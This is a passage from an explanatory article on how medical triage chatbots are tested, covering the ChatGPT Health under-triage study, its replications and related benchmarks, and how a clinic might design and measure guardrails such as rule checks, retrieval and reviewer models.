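The 16 variations add little information, because ChatGPT Health usually gave the same answer to all versions of a vignette. The within-case correlation in these 64 answers is about 0.62, which gives an effective sample size of

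64 ÷ (1 + 15 × 0.62) ≈ 6

If the 64 answers were independent, the 95% confidence interval would run from about 39% to 64%. Three misses in six independent cases give an interval from 12% to 88%. Even that interval understates the uncertainty, because it treats the vignettes as a random sample of patients' emergencies, when the researchers chose them.

The figure also depends on which cases count as emergencies. In late January the researchers added four textbook emergencies (stroke, a severe allergic reaction, meningitis, and a tear in the body's main artery), and ChatGPT Health got all 128 answers right. Adding these to the original 64 would lower the under-triage rate to 33 in 192, or 17%, though OpenAI may have updated the product between the two rounds. The researchers accepted either C or D for another 24 vignettes, including suspected appendicitis and bleeding from the gut. C therefore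 counted as correct for a patient with a bleeding ulcer but as a dangerous error for a patient with asthma.

The study shows that ChatGPT Health usually gave this asthma patient less urgent advice than the guidelines call for. In the version with measurements, its explanation noted that carbon dioxide was building up in the patient's blood, an early sign of failing breathing, but treated the patient's ability to speak in full sentences as reassuring. For the diabetic patient, it sometimes identified "early or mild" ketoacidosis but still advised waiting. The researchers concluded that it recognises emergencies with classic symptoms but misses those that are still developing. That is plausible and worth testing, but it is based on two developing emergencies and four classic ones.

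### Reassuring relatives and crisis messages

The study's abstract also reported that advice shifted when friends or family played the symptoms down. On vignettes with two acceptable levels, ChatGPT Health departed from its usual answer in 8 of 240 trials when no one played the symptoms down and in 32 of 240 when a friend or relative did. The odds ratio was 11.7, with a 95% confidence interval from 3.7 to 36.6.

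This finding is less alarming than it sounds. According to the researchers' replies to reviewers, 21 of those 40 changed answers became less urgent, so the other 19 became more urgent, although reassurance would be expected to make answers less urgent. Only 3 of the 480 answers to these vignettes fell below the acceptable range, so nearly all the changed answers stayed within it. On urgent vignettes with a single right answer, under-triage occurred in 15 of 112 answers with the relative and 20 of 112 without, a difference that could easily be chance.

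The finding about suicide is more worrying. ChatGPT can show a "Help is available" banner with the number of a US crisis line. The researchers tested it on seven scenarios about suicidal thoughts, each in two versions, and ran 16 variations of each of the 14 resulting vignettes. The banner appeared in 41 of 224 answers, and in 10 of the 14 vignettes it never appeared. For one patient who had thought of a method of suicide, the banner appeared all 16 times when the message contained only symptoms and history, but never when it also contained normal laboratory results.

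In Mount Sinai's *Research Identifies Blind Spots in AI Medical Triage* (2026), the study's senior author, Girish Nadkarni, calls these alerts "inverted relative to clinical risk". The counts support "unpredictable" better than "inverted". Among patients with active suicidal thoughts, the banner appeared in 16 of 96 answers when they had thought of a method and 23 of 96 when they hadn't. The 16 come from one vignette and the 23 from two versions of one scenario, so a single extra vignette could have reversed the order. Unpredictable alerts are still a serious problem, because a clinic can't plan around a warning that disappears when somebody pastes in blood test results.

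An answer can also mention a crisis and still leave out much of what the patient needs. *Large language models for late-life depression*, a test of three chatbots, rated the crisis response complete in 12 of 30 answers from ChatGPT, 8 of 30 from Gemini and 4 of 30 from Doubao.

### What the reviewers and OpenAI said

The reviewers of *ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations* raised most of these problems before the study came out, and *Nature Medicine* published their reports. One reviewer noticed that only four vignettes were clear emergencies, asked for tests with other prompts, and suggested letting the chatbot answer freely. After the revision, the same reviewer wrote that the model "isn't truly being stress tested 960 times", because most of the variations hardly affected its answers. Another pointed out that people in a true emergency are more likely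 to call an ambulance than to consult a chatbot.

The researchers responded by adding the textbook emergencies and describing the study as a stress test. They acknowledged that forcing the chatbot to answer with a letter can't capture hedged advice, and that they had tried no other prompts. As for the small sample, they argued that the failures were unambiguous, since ketoacidosis is by definition an emergency. They also argued that the true error rate is probably higher than 52%, because real patients describe their symptoms less clearly than a doctor writing a vignette. That is reasonable for a patient who leaves out something important, but it doesn't account for the possibility that the chatbot would ask for the missing information.

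OpenAI made this last point its main objection. Its spokesperson told Healthcare Brew (2026) that the study was "a misleading reflection of its performance in real-world scenarios". According to Medical Economics, the company said ChatGPT Health is built for conversations in which patients answer follow-up questions, not for a single recommendation from a single prompt. It also told Pulse, a magazine for British GPs, that it continuously updates the model. Nadkarni replied in Healthcare Brew that people will use the tool for triage regardless of its terms. That addresses OpenAI's statement that the product isn't meant for diagnosis, but we still don't know how the tool would have performed in a conversation.

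### Repeating the test in other formats

The original message included unusual instructions to rely only on the information given, answer with one letter and a confidence percentage, and choose a level even if the chatbot would normally ask a question first. In *Evaluation format, not only model capability, shapes measured triage failure*, Fraile Navarro, Sheng and colleagues (2026) ran two studies to see how much these instructions matter. They couldn't access ChatGPT Health in Australia, so they tested general models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google.

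For the first study, they wrote 17 new scenarios with the help of language models and gave them to five models. The models chose the right level 63.6% of the time with the exam-style instructions, and 70.1% of the time when the messages sounded like a patient's and the models could answer freely. The effect was much larger in an asthma case. When asked for a letter, GPT-5.2 chose emergency care in 4 of 25 tries, Gemini 3 Flash in 6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro in none. When asked to answer in prose, all three models recommended it in all 25 tries. Two Claude models recommended it every time in both formats.

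An early version of the paper reported only this study and concluded that natural conversation rescues the models' triage. The second study used the 60 original vignettes, with six models and four formats:

- the original message with all its instructions;
- the original wording without the special instructions, answered in prose;
- a rewrite in a patient's voice with the same facts, answered in prose;
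- the same rewrite, answered with one letter.

A doctor checked the rewrites, and the team replaced eight that had changed the content or the urgency. Two language models then assigned each prose answer to one of the four levels.

This time, combining natural wording with free answers didn't improve accuracy. Overall accuracy was 81.8% with the original message, 80.6% when only the special instructions were removed, and 78.7% with the patient's wording and a prose answer. It was highest, at 84.4%, when the models answered the patient's wording with a letter. These differences are small, and the significance tests don't fully account for the links between related cases. The differences were much larger on the four emergency vignettes. The table gives the share of answers scored as under-triage.

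| Vignette | ChatGPT Health, 16 variations | Six models, original message | Original wording, prose answer | Patient's wording, prose answer | Patient's wording, one letter |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asthma, with measurements | 81% | 0% | 8% | 38% | 0% |
| Asthma, symptoms only | 94% | 67% | 83% | 100% | 83% |
| Ketoacidosis, with measurements | 31% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Ketoacidosis, symptoms only | 0% | 0% | 50% | 63% | 0% |
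| All four | 52% | 17% | 35% | 50% | 21% |

The 50% in the fifth column doesn't confirm the original 52%, because the two figures come from different failures. ChatGPT Health never under-triaged the ketoacidosis patient without measurements, while the six models usually did when they answered in prose. ChatGPT Health did under-triage most versions of the asthma case with measurements, which the six models mostly got right.

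Every prose answer that counted as under-triage was scored as C, "see a doctor within 24 to 48 hours", but the answers were more urgent than that. For the ketoacidosis patient without measurements, the models typically wrote that this looked like ketoacidosis, that the patient should check their glucose and ketones now and be seen today, and that they should go to the emergency department if the results were high or they couldn't check. The scale has no level for "today". The two judging models had instructions to score the main recommendation and ignore the conditions attached to it, so they chose C.

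Across all 60 vignettes, about 60% of the prose answers made emergency care depend on information the model didn't have, and 37% included a question for the patient. Converting such answers to a single letter is partly guesswork. When the models answered the original wording in prose, the under-triage rate on the four emergencies was 46% by one judge's labels and 25% by the other's.

Fraile Navarro and colleagues give three reasons why the first study's result didn't hold. Its scenarios were new, and some of its patient messages left out measurements, whereas the second study kept every fact the same. The first study also changed several things at once, including the background instructions and the answer format. Finally, only its prose answers went through a judge, which can assign the wrong letter to sound advice. Asking models to answer with a letter made three of them look dangerous on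 an asthma case in the first study, but made the same kind of advice look safer in the second.

The authors conclude that the rate is "a property of the measurement", which is mostly right for the headline number. But patients read prose, and the format with the lowest rates on patient wording forbids any explanation, so no patient would see its output. If a model chooses D when forced to give a letter but writes "be seen today, urgent care or the emergency department", the patient gets the written advice and may well choose urgent care. The models also produced a separate answer for each format, so, as the authors acknowledge, the study can't show whether the advice itself changed or only its score.

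Their comparison with ChatGPT Health is also weaker than it looks. They used only one of the 16 variations, a patient of unstated race with no reassuring relative and no obstacle to care. On that variation ChatGPT Health under-triaged one of four emergency vignettes, and they treat this 25%, not 52%, as the fair comparison. But that variation was the only one of the 16 in which ChatGPT Health sent the asthma patient without measurements to the emergency department.

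The variations also affected some models more than others. In a side test with the original messages, Claude Opus 4.6 sent the ketoacidosis patient without measurements to the emergency department 8 times out of 8 when no relative had played down the symptoms, but only once in 8 when a relative had. GPT-5.2 sent the patient there all 16 times, with or without the relative. An evaluator who had dropped the reassuring relative from the test because it hardly affected ChatGPT Health would have missed this difference between the models.

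The doctor who audited the replication disagreed that the asthma case required emergency care, at least for a patient who could still speak in full sentences. If that doctor is right, 28 of the original 33 errors were not errors. The original researchers had cited British and American asthma guidelines, and one doctor's opinion isn't enough to overrule them, but it does show that doctors outside a panel may not share its consensus. The same doctor rated 20 of 23 sampled answers as safe, but the sample was small and deliberately included many difficult answers, so the result is weak evidence about safety in general.

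The Mount Sinai researchers don't appear to have replied publicly to the replication. They have said they will test later versions of ChatGPT Health, and two of them joined a team that ran the same test on OpenEvidence, the consultation tool for clinicians. In *OpenEvidence errs on the safe side in a structured test*, Jia, Omar and colleagues (2026) found that it under-triaged 12.5% of the emergencies, all in messages without measurements. If the team used the same 64 messages, that is eight answers, and this favorable result has the same sample weakness as the ChatGPT Health result.

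### Psychiatric emergencies

*Single-turn emergency psychiatric triage across 15 frontier AI chatbots* (Weilnhammer, Luettgau and colleagues, 2026), a larger test, found a very different pattern. It used 112 vignettes about problems such as psychosis, eating disorders and drug use, with 28 at each of four levels of urgency. GPT-5.4 wrote the vignettes, a psychiatrist checked them, and Claude Opus 4.6 turned them into messages from patients or relatives. Several authors work for Microsoft, which sells a health chatbot, but its models weren't tested.

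The chatbots under-triaged 23 of 415 emergencies, or 5.5%. The 95% confidence interval, which accounts for the repeated use of the same vignettes and chatbots, runs from 1.8% to 15.9%. Treating the answers as independent would have made the interval less than half as wide.

The 23 misses came from only 9 of the 28 emergency vignettes. Seven chatbots missed the emergency in a patient with panic disorder who had barely eaten for five days and couldn't stay safe alone, and five missed it in a person with dementia and sudden severe confusion. The chatbots often described the danger accurately in their written reasons but chose a lower level of urgency because the patient wasn't suicidal or violent. In two cases the chatbot recommended immediate hospital care but picked the letter for care within 24 to 48 hours, so a wrong letter doesn't always mean the advice was wrong.

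Of all 786 errors, 763 (97%) were towards more urgent care than the case called for. Four chatbots didn't get a single one of the 28 cases in the second-lowest category right, usually because they rated them too high. This caution made overall accuracy a poor guide to safety:

| Chatbot | Overall accuracy | Emergencies missed |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 42.0% | 0 of 28 |
| Qwen3-235B | 49.1% | 8 of 28 |
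| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 67.9% | 1 of 28 |
| Grok-4 | 71.8% | 1 of 26 |

A clinic that chose by accuracy would prefer Qwen to GPT-4o, even though GPT-4o missed none of the 28 emergencies. But the clinic shouldn't rely too heavily on that perfect record either, since by the rule of three, it is compatible with a true miss rate of almost 11%.

Most of the over-triage seems to come from where each chatbot sets the cutoffs between urgency levels. The chatbots ranked the cases by urgency in much the same order. When the researchers adjusted each chatbot's labels with a fixed rule, average accuracy on reworded versions of the same cases rose from 51% to 68%, and no chatbot missed more emergencies than before. A developer may be able to reduce false alarms easily once the clinic has decided how much weight to give each kind of error, though nobody has shown that the adjustment works on new cases.

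The chatbots' stated confidence didn't help identify missed emergencies. They rated their confidence as high in 96% of answers, including all 23 missed emergencies. A clinic that sent only low-confidence answers to a nurse would have sent none of those 23. ChatGPT Health's confidence percentages were little better. Its average confidence was 79% when right and 76% when wrong, and among answers to the same vignette, confidence didn't predict accuracy.

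Answer format mattered less in this study. The chatbots recognised 96% of emergencies when they gave one sentence of advice, compared with 94% when they answered with a letter. The scoring rule may partly explain this. The judging model had to score the most urgent action in the advice, so "go to the emergency department if your ketones are high" would probably have counted as D. Fraile Navarro and colleagues told their judges to do the opposite. Two careful teams could therefore score the same sentence differently and publish very different rates of missed emergencies.

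The direction of error also varies between tests. In the late-life depression test, all three chatbots under-triaged more often than they over-triaged. ChatGPT under-triaged in 10.0% of answers and over-triaged in 7.8%, while Doubao under-triaged in 22.2% and over-triaged in 11.1%. An evaluator therefore can't assume that chatbots are generally too cautious about mental health.

### When members of the public use the chatbot

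All these tests gave a model a complete description of the patient. In the Oxford study *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public* (2026), Bean, Payne and colleagues gave the description to people instead. They recruited 1,298 adults in the UK and used ten written scenarios in which participants had to imagine being ill. Participants had to say what might be wrong and what kind of care they needed, from self-care to an ambulance. They were randomly assigned to use GPT-4o, Llama 3, Command R+ or, in the control group, whatever source they would normally use.

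When given the scenarios directly, the models named a relevant condition in 94.9% of cases and chose the right level of care in 56.3%. People who used the same models named a relevant condition in fewer than 34.5% of cases and chose the right level of care in fewer than 44.2%, which was no better than the control group.

The conversations show some of the reasons. People often left out important symptoms, and the models often mentioned several possible conditions without making clear which one mattered. Small differences in wording could also lead to dangerous advice. Two people described nearly the same symptoms of bleeding around the brain, and a chatbot told one of them to seek emergency care and the other to lie down in a dark room.

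The three models date from 2024, and newer ones may ask better questions, so the measured gap could be out of date. The participants were also healthy people acting out a script, and someone in real pain might describe it better, or might panic and describe it worse. The method is still the best available check on whether good answers lead to good decisions. When Bean and colleagues replaced the participants with language models playing patients, the simulated patients did better than the real people and didn't predict where real people would fail. In *Insights from CODEX Director Sumant Ranji, MD, SFHM*, which discusses this study alongside the one on ChatGPT Health, Ranji calls performance in real triage the litmus test for these tools and says human clinicians are still ahead there.

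### Checks for the clinic's own test

The clinic can ask about 64 different emergencies once each for the same grading effort as asking about four emergencies 16 times each. If an assistant handles all 64 correctly, the upper bound on its miss rate is about 5%. The set should include both textbook emergencies and ones that are still developing, such as an asthma attack that keeps returning. A smaller side test can then vary the relative, the obstacles to care and the patient's background.

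The main result should come from prose answers in the form patients will see. Running the same cases again, but making the assistant choose a letter, helps find the cause of a miss. If the assistant correctly chooses D but writes "see someone soon", the developer probably has to fix the wording of the advice. If both the letter and the prose are too low, the assistant has misjudged the urgency, and clearer wording won't help.

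Before anyone reads the answers, the clinic also needs a written rule for scoring conditional advice. The clinic should add a "today" level to the scale and separately record any condition and whether the patient could check it. "Go in if your ketones are high" is good advice for someone with test strips at home, but for someone without them it is safe only if the answer also includes what to do when they can't test. Two people should score a sample of answers independently. If their miss rates differ as much as the judges' did in the replication, the clinic should rewrite the rule before comparing A and B.

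OpenAI's objection about conversations is fair, and the clinic can address it with scripts. Fraile Navarro and colleagues propose writing the patient's answers in advance, so that an assistant gets the ketone result only if it asks about ketones. Every assistant then faces the same patient, without a second language model making up the answers. The clinic should score the final advice and also count the turns before the assistant mentions emergency care, because a patient with a worsening asthma attack may stop typing after the first reply.

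Scripts can't show what patients leave out or misunderstand, so some real people have to try A and B as well. If one assistant led 44% of users to the right level of care and the other 56%, about 270 people in each group, with one scenario each, would usually be enough to detect the difference. A clinic group could afford that, but the test would be too small to measure errors as rare as 1 in 1,000.

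Clinicians who did not write the cases should set the right answers independently. The three physicians in the ChatGPT Health study worked from the same guidelines, and their agreement (kappa) was 0.90. In the psychiatric study, 50 clinicians rated the vignettes without discussing them, and their kappa was only 0.50. At least three quarters of them agreed on a single level for 62 of the 112 vignettes. The under-triage rate rose from 5.5% to 8.1% when the researchers counted a case as an emergency only if at least 75% of the clinicians had rated it as one. The clinic should report its results under both kinds of label and keep disputed cases out of the main miss rate.

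Finally, under-triage and over-triage need separate rates, each with its own denominator. *Clinical accuracy, safety, triage, and test-retest consistency of general-purpose large language models* tested three chatbots on questions about breathing problems and reported the rates this way. ChatGPT-5.5 under-triaged 4.7% of all its answers but 8% of its answers to high-risk questions. For Grok 4.1, the rates were 13.3% and 22%. The rates for all answers include many questions where a dangerous delay was unlikely.

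An assistant that under-triaged 8% of the clinic's 1,000 emergencies a year would miss 80 of them. If it also over-triaged 5% of the other 99,000 questions, it would send 4,950 people to more urgent care than they needed. The combined error rate would be about 5%, almost all of it over-triage.

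## Designing guardrails and measuring what they catch

Whichever assistant the clinic picks will still give some dangerous answers, so the clinic needs automatic ways to stop those answers before patients read them. A guardrail can screen the question, control the information the model uses, or check the finished answer. Each kind stops some errors and misses others, so the clinic has to test each guardrail on the errors that A and B actually make.

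### Catch rates and false alarms

Two rates describe how well a guardrail works:

catch rate = (severe errors it stops) ÷ (all severe errors)

false-alarm rate = (acceptable answers it stops) ÷ (all acceptable answers)

If nothing else checks the answers, the residual risk is

severe error rate × (1 − catch rate)

Planting known errors is the simplest way to measure both rates. Ghafouri (2026), in *Can LLM Judges Catch Unsafe Clinical Actions?*, started with 193 correct runs of software agents working in a simulated medical record and made 416 copies with one fault each, such as the wrong patient or a tenfold dose. Six openly downloadable models then judged both sets. Gemma 3 27B, which tied for best overall, flagged 85% of the faulty runs and 3% of the correct ones.

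Suppose a check does equally well on the clinic's 100,000 answers a year.

| | A | B |
|---|---|---|
| Severe errors before the check | 100 | 10 |
| Severe errors it stops | 85 | 8 or 9 |
| Acceptable answers it stops | about 3,000 | about 3,000 |
| Share of alarms that are real | 1 in 36 | 1 in 350 |
| Severe errors that get through | 15 | 1 or 2 |

Most of the alarms are false because A gives 999 acceptable answers for every severe error, so wrongly flagging 3% of the acceptable answers produces far more alarms than catching 85% of the severe errors. Ghafouri calculates that even if 1 run in 100 were faulty, only 25% of the best judge's warnings would be real. The problem grows as severe errors become rarer, so B's reviewers see ten times as many false alarms for each real one as A's reviewers do.

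The table also shows that A with this check lets through more severe errors than B without one. To match B, A would need a guardrail that catches 90% of its severe errors.

### Limits on scope

The bluntest guardrail stops the assistant from answering questions on some topics. The clinic might send every question about a child, a pregnancy or chemotherapy to a nurse. This prevents all of the assistant's errors on those topics, as long as the filter recognises the questions, but doesn't reduce errors on other topics.

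*When Medical Safety Alignment Fails* (2026) tested four general-purpose safety filters on 1,100 high-risk medical queries and 1,000 harmless clinical questions. Three of the filters blocked 95% to 99% of the high-risk queries but also 3.8% to 7.4% of the harmless questions. At those rates, the clinic could turn away 3,800 to 7,400 ordinary questions a year. The fourth, OpenAI's moderation filter, blocked only 0.2% of the harmless questions but missed more than half of the high-risk queries.

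These filters check only what the user asks, so they can't stop a wrong answer to a harmless question. For example, it is reasonable to ask whether ibuprofen is safe with warfarin, and the only danger is a wrong reply.

### Fixed rules for red flags and doses

A fixed rule always gives the same result for the same facts. One rule might require emergency advice for chest pressure with sweating, and another might forbid recommending more than a drug's maximum daily dose. Clinicians can read, debate and correct such rules, which they can't do with a language model's internal workings.

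Dose limits suit this method well. The rule-based checker in Ghafouri's study caught all 18 doses that were wrong by a factor of ten, whereas MedGemma 27B, a model tuned for medicine, missed four of the nine tenfold overdoses. But the checker caught only 30% of the cases where the unit changed and the number stayed the same, and none where the agent had used the wrong code for a test, drug or referral. Rules catch only the kinds of error that people anticipated when writing them. The checker's false-alarm rate is unknown because Ghafouri had used it to select the correct runs.

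Patients describe their symptoms in ordinary sentences, which rules can't process directly, so most current systems have a language model pick out the symptoms and leave the decision to the rules. *Auditable Emergency Triage for Maternal and Newborn Care in India* (2026) describes a live service that works this way, run by the health organisation Noora Health. Moving to rules raised the share of emergencies it recognised from 56.5% to 81.0%. The reported scores imply that the share of its emergency alerts that were correct fell from about 65% to 62%, a small drop given how many more emergencies it found. The service has since handled 152,421 queries and flagged 18.7% of them as emergencies, and clinicians have added 48 rules. Its reported over-escalation rate is 17.8%, with no increase in missed emergencies. However, nurses supply the live count of misses, so it wouldn't include an emergency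 that they also overlooked.

*ALLMTS* goes further by having the model work through the commercial guidelines that telephone nurses use. The model chooses a guideline and answers its questions about the patient, and the guideline determines the urgency. Accuracy was 95% and over-triage was at most 2%, compared with 47% and up to 50% for a model asked directly. The model worked from brief intake notes, so the gain may not carry over to messages that patients write themselves.

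*From Clinical Judgment to Checkable Rules* (2026) describes clinician-written rules for mental-health chatbots. A language model supplies 15 of the 16 facts that the rules use. If the model gets those facts wrong, the software will apply the rules correctly to an inaccurate description of the patient. The software can prove that it applied the rules consistently, but not that the facts match what the person wrote. However, a clinician who finds a bad decision can see which fact or rule caused it.

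A rule in the model's instructions is weaker than one that runs outside the model. *SIM-UT* (2026) tested triage chatbots in simulated conversations where the user first described an emergency and then played it down. The chatbots often recognised the emergency but later withdrew their advice. In a version for Kenya, they initially kept to it in only 2 of 9 scenarios. Written instructions helped, but some failures came from the software that routed messages around the model, and the chatbots held firm in every scenario only after the developers changed that too. The clinic's software could keep an emergency warning in place until a nurse removes it, whatever the patient types next. This would also prevent a warning from disappearing the way ChatGPT Health's crisis banner did when a message included normal blood results.

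### Retrieval from approved sources

Retrieval from clinic-approved sources can correct facts that the model learned wrongly or that have changed since its training, but it can't help if the search returns the wrong passage or the patient leaves out a key detail.

In *Safety and accuracy diverge across deployment conditions in clinical large language models*, Wind, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) measured how much protection it gives. They gave 200 text-based multiple-choice radiology questions to 34 models that anyone can run locally. A radiologist had marked every answer option that could plausibly lead to meaningful harm, delay or major mismanagement. Choosing a wrong option with this mark counted as a high-risk error, a broader category than the clinic's severe error.

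Each model answered every question under six conditions, for a total of 40,800 answers. Depending on the condition, the model had no sources, a short explanation written by a clinician who knew the right answer, the same explanation with one distracting sentence, passages from an ordinary search, a report from a multi-step search, or as much retrieved text as it could take in. Both searches used the reference site Radiopaedia. The last column of the table counts dangerous errors made with high confidence, meaning the model gave mostly the same answer when asked repeatedly.

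| What the model had to work from | Accuracy | High-risk errors | Confident dangerous errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| No sources | 73.5% | 12.0% | 8.0% |
| Clinician's explanation | 94.1% | 2.6% | 1.6% |
| Explanation with a distracting sentence | 92.5% | 3.5% | 2.3% |
| Ordinary retrieval | 76.0% | 9.6% | 5.7% |
| Multi-step retrieval | 78.1% | 10.3% | 8.0% |
| As much text as possible | 74.0% | 10.6% | 6.0% |

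The clinician who wrote the explanation knew the answer, so the explanation sets an upper limit on what a guardrail could achieve and could not itself be deployed. Even with a correct explanation, the models chose a dangerous option on about one in 38 questions. Ordinary retrieval reduced high-risk errors by only a quarter as much as the explanation did.

Multi-step retrieval was more accurate than ordinary retrieval, but it led to slightly more high-risk errors and clearly more confident errors. The difference in high-risk errors was 0.7 points, little more than one question per model, and could easily reverse in another test. The rise in confident errors is harder to dismiss. Compared with having no sources, multi-step retrieval increased confident errors in 18 of the 34 models and reduced them in 14. A clinic that switched to multi-step retrieval because of its higher accuracy could have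 made its assistant more dangerous.

The high-risk errors were also concentrated in a few questions. When the models had no sources, 15 of the 200 questions accounted for nearly half of these errors, and on one question all 34 models were wrong and 33 chose a dangerous option. A clinic can send the few known types of problem question to a person or handle them with a fixed rule.

Wind and colleagues conclude that safety depends more on how a clinic sets up a model than on which model it uses. The six conditions they tested accounted for 45% of the variation in high-risk errors, while the model's family accounted for only 8%. But two of the conditions nearly gave away the answer, which must have inflated the 45% figure. The practical lesson that better sources matter more than additional text doesn't depend on that figure. The error rates are rough because a second radiologist who labelled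 the options independently agreed with the first on only 59.8% of the high-risk labels, and because multiple-choice questions can't show whether a model would omit a warning or ask the patient a question.

These results seem to conflict with NOHARM, where four clinical tools with retrieval had the lowest rates of severe error. The tools in NOHARM were finished commercial products whose makers had tuned their instructions, while Wind and colleagues added one fixed set of search results to models of every size. Both findings fit the view that the benefit of retrieval depends largely on the quality of the passages it finds.

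A further check can compare the answer with the retrieved source. *Mitigating Hallucinations in Medical Question Answering on ESC Cardiology Guidelines* (2026) describes a system that did this for European heart guidelines. Experts reviewed 100 claims that the automatic check had accepted and found five errors, which implies an error rate of about 3.2% among all accepted claims. The errors were small deviations from the guideline, such as a heart-rate threshold of 175 beats per minute instead of 170, rather than invented claims. A second model's check had already contradicted three of the five and marked a fourth as unverifiable, so having a person review disagreements would have caught most of them.

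### Abstaining when unsure

An assistant could also withhold answers it isn't sure of. *Knowing When Not to Answer* (2026) tested models on scientific claims and biomedical questions. Withholding the least confident answers often halved the error rate among the rest, but it meant answering fewer questions.

That result gives every error equal weight, and dangerous errors may not be the ones a model is unsure about. When the models in the study by Wind and colleagues had no sources, their average confidence was 94.9% on correct answers and 87.8% on high-risk errors. Two thirds of the high-risk errors came with confidence of at least 80%, so a filter that withheld every answer below that level would have caught only a third of them. With multi-step retrieval, it would have caught only about a fifth. In the psychiatric triage test, the chatbots were also highly confident in their answers on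 all 23 emergencies they missed.

*Evaluating Large Language Model Raters for German Open-Response Clinical Questions* (2026) reports that physicians declined to judge more often as questions got harder, while the models used as raters rarely declined. If a model that checks another model's answers never abstains, the clinic can't tell from its output which verdicts a doctor should review.

Abstaining makes more sense when the question lacks necessary information. *Knowing When to Abstain* (2026) presents MedAbstain, a test that removes needed context from medical questions and lets the model decline to answer. In a clinic, an assistant in that position should usually ask for the missing detail, because refusing to discuss a headache, for example, protects the developer but doesn't help the patient.

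### Review by a second model

A second model can read the draft answer and approve, rewrite or block it. *LingSante MedGuard Technical Report* (2026) describes a model built for this purpose (unrelated to the MedGuard test of fairness and privacy). It labels an answer safe or unsafe and gives a reason, and it labels the answer unsafe if a safety concern is unresolved. It is trained in the separate skills this judgement requires, including recalculating scores, matching lab values to the right test, and checking whether a cited guideline applies to the patient.

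One of the report's examples shows why "unsafe" needs a careful definition. An answer recommends a statin, which may well be right, but wrongly cites a US guideline that excludes patients with cholesterol as high as this one's. A clinic that wants to stop only severe errors would count an alarm on this answer as false. The model's F1 scores of 82% to 87% don't show how often such false alarms would happen, because F1 combines caught errors and false alarms in one number and depends on how common unsafe answers are in the test.

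The reviewer needs access to the same information as the first model. When Ghafouri's judges read only an agent's final answer, they flagged more than half of the correct runs and did no better than chance on faults that left the answer unchanged. When they could also read the agent's actions and the patient's records, they flagged about 7% of correct runs and caught most faults. Adding the agent's reasoning didn't help overall, and it made misreported lab values harder to catch. In a review of 40 runs that judges had passed as safe, nine of the explanations showed that the judge had noticed a value contradicting the record but approved the run anyway.

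Wu and colleagues tested whether such review makes advice safer on the NOHARM cases. They used leading models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google in three arrangements, in which a model revised its own answer, a second model revised the first one's answer, or one model combined several independent answers. Some teams did worse than the best single model. The gains depended mainly on having a strong model at the end, since a weak final reviewer can remove good advice as well as bad. When the final reviewer and team size were the same, teams with models from different developers scored 2.6 points higher than a model reviewing itself. That fits the idea that models from different companies make partly different mistakes. But good advice can also raise this severity-weighted score, so the gain doesn't measure how many severe errors the second model stopped.

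Voting is a poorer use of several models than review, because a vote can only choose among the existing answers, while a reviewer can add a missing test or warning. When Wind and colleagues had eight models answer each question repeatedly and took the most common answer, the error rates changed by less than a percentage point. They also formed four teams of three models, and on average the teams did slightly worse than their own best member on both accuracy and high-risk errors. On about 6% of questions, all three members chose the same wrong answer, and a clinician who saw them agree would have had good reason to trust it.

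Combining different kinds of checks works better than using several of the same kind. In Ghafouri's study, a majority of the six judges caught 87% of the faults and the rule-based checker caught 71%, but together they caught 97%. The judges caught wrong codes that the checker missed, and the checker caught false claims that orders had been completed, which the judges missed.

### Why missing advice gets through

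Automatic checkers are good at finding wrong statements but often miss omissions. Fox, Markham and colleagues (2026) measured this difference in *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence*, using notes that software writes from recorded consultations. They built 500 pairs of notes, each with a sound note and a copy containing one error, and measured how often a judging model scored the faulty copy lower. Guessing would give 50%. Eight versions of the judge scored 79% to 94% when the copy contained an added or altered fact, but only 50% to 63% when a fact was missing.

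Omissions may be harder for a model judge to catch than false statements because a false statement gives it text to compare with the source, while an omission gives it no obvious place to start. New wording, repeated votes and automatic tuning of the instructions changed how often the judges raised alarms but did not make them better at telling incomplete notes from complete ones.

Omissions were easier to detect when the system first listed every fact established in the consultation and then checked the note for each one, but it still missed most incomplete notes. One version caught 24.6% of incomplete notes and falsely flagged 2.7% of complete ones. A cheaper version caught 36.9% and falsely flagged 6.2%.

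For A, this could undo much of the benefit in the earlier table. Suppose 80 of its 100 severe errors are omissions, as in NOHARM, and the check catches 85% of dangerous statements but only 25% of omissions:

severe errors stopped = 20 × 0.85 + 80 × 0.25 = 37

The check then lets 63 severe errors through instead of 15. Advice may be harder to check than notes, because a fact missing from a note can be found in the recording of the consultation, while a patient's message doesn't show which warnings the answer should include. The clinic's doctors can list the required warnings for common problems. For instance, an answer about a headache would have to mention sudden onset, fever with a stiff neck, and loss of vision, and the software would check for each one by name.

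### An assistant that gives no advice

Google researchers have tested a much stricter limit. *Towards physician-centered oversight of conversational diagnostic AI* (Vedadi, Barrett and colleagues, 2025) describes g-AMIE, a system that interviews patients but isn't allowed to give them individual advice, such as a likely diagnosis or a recommended test or treatment, even if they ask.

One part of the system interviews the patient. It takes a history, lists possible diagnoses, asks questions to narrow the list, and then reads a summary back to the patient. A separate agent checks each reply before the patient sees it and rewrites any that contain advice, making at most three attempts per turn to keep the conversation moving. The system then writes a medical note and a draft message with a diagnosis and plan. A physician reads both beside the full conversation, edits them, and either authorises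 the message or asks for a follow-up consultation.

The trial used 60 invented cases. Actors played each patient three times, once with g-AMIE, once with a primary care physician newly qualified for independent practice, and once with a nurse practitioner or physician assistant. Like g-AMIE, the clinicians were not allowed to give advice. Experienced physicians, who didn't know who had done the interview, then reviewed the notes and messages, and other physicians rated the results.

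Raters found no individual advice in 90.0% of g-AMIE's conversations, compared with 91.7% for the nurse practitioners and physician assistants and 71.7% for the physicians. None of g-AMIE's lapses was a definite breach, but with only 60 conversations, the true rate of definite breaches could still be up to 5% by the rule of three. It is also not always clear what counts as individual advice, since three raters who labelled 1,309 turns of earlier conversations agreed on only 80% of them.

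g-AMIE asked about 64.2% of the warning signs on each case's list, while the two groups of clinicians asked about 40.0% and 51.7%. Its first diagnosis was right in 81.7% of cases, compared with 53.3% for the physicians and 63.3% for the other clinicians. The reviewing physicians accepted 93.3% of its messages, with or without edits. Their review took about 40% less time than a full text consultation had taken in an earlier study.

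The physician's check added less than intended. Edits improved g-AMIE's diagnoses in 6.7% of cases and made them worse in 21.7%, and raters judged that the physician had not edited the message appropriately in 43.3%. Some mistakes began in the interview summary. In one case, g-AMIE overlooked pain in the upper right abdomen and therefore rated an inflamed gallbladder as less likely.

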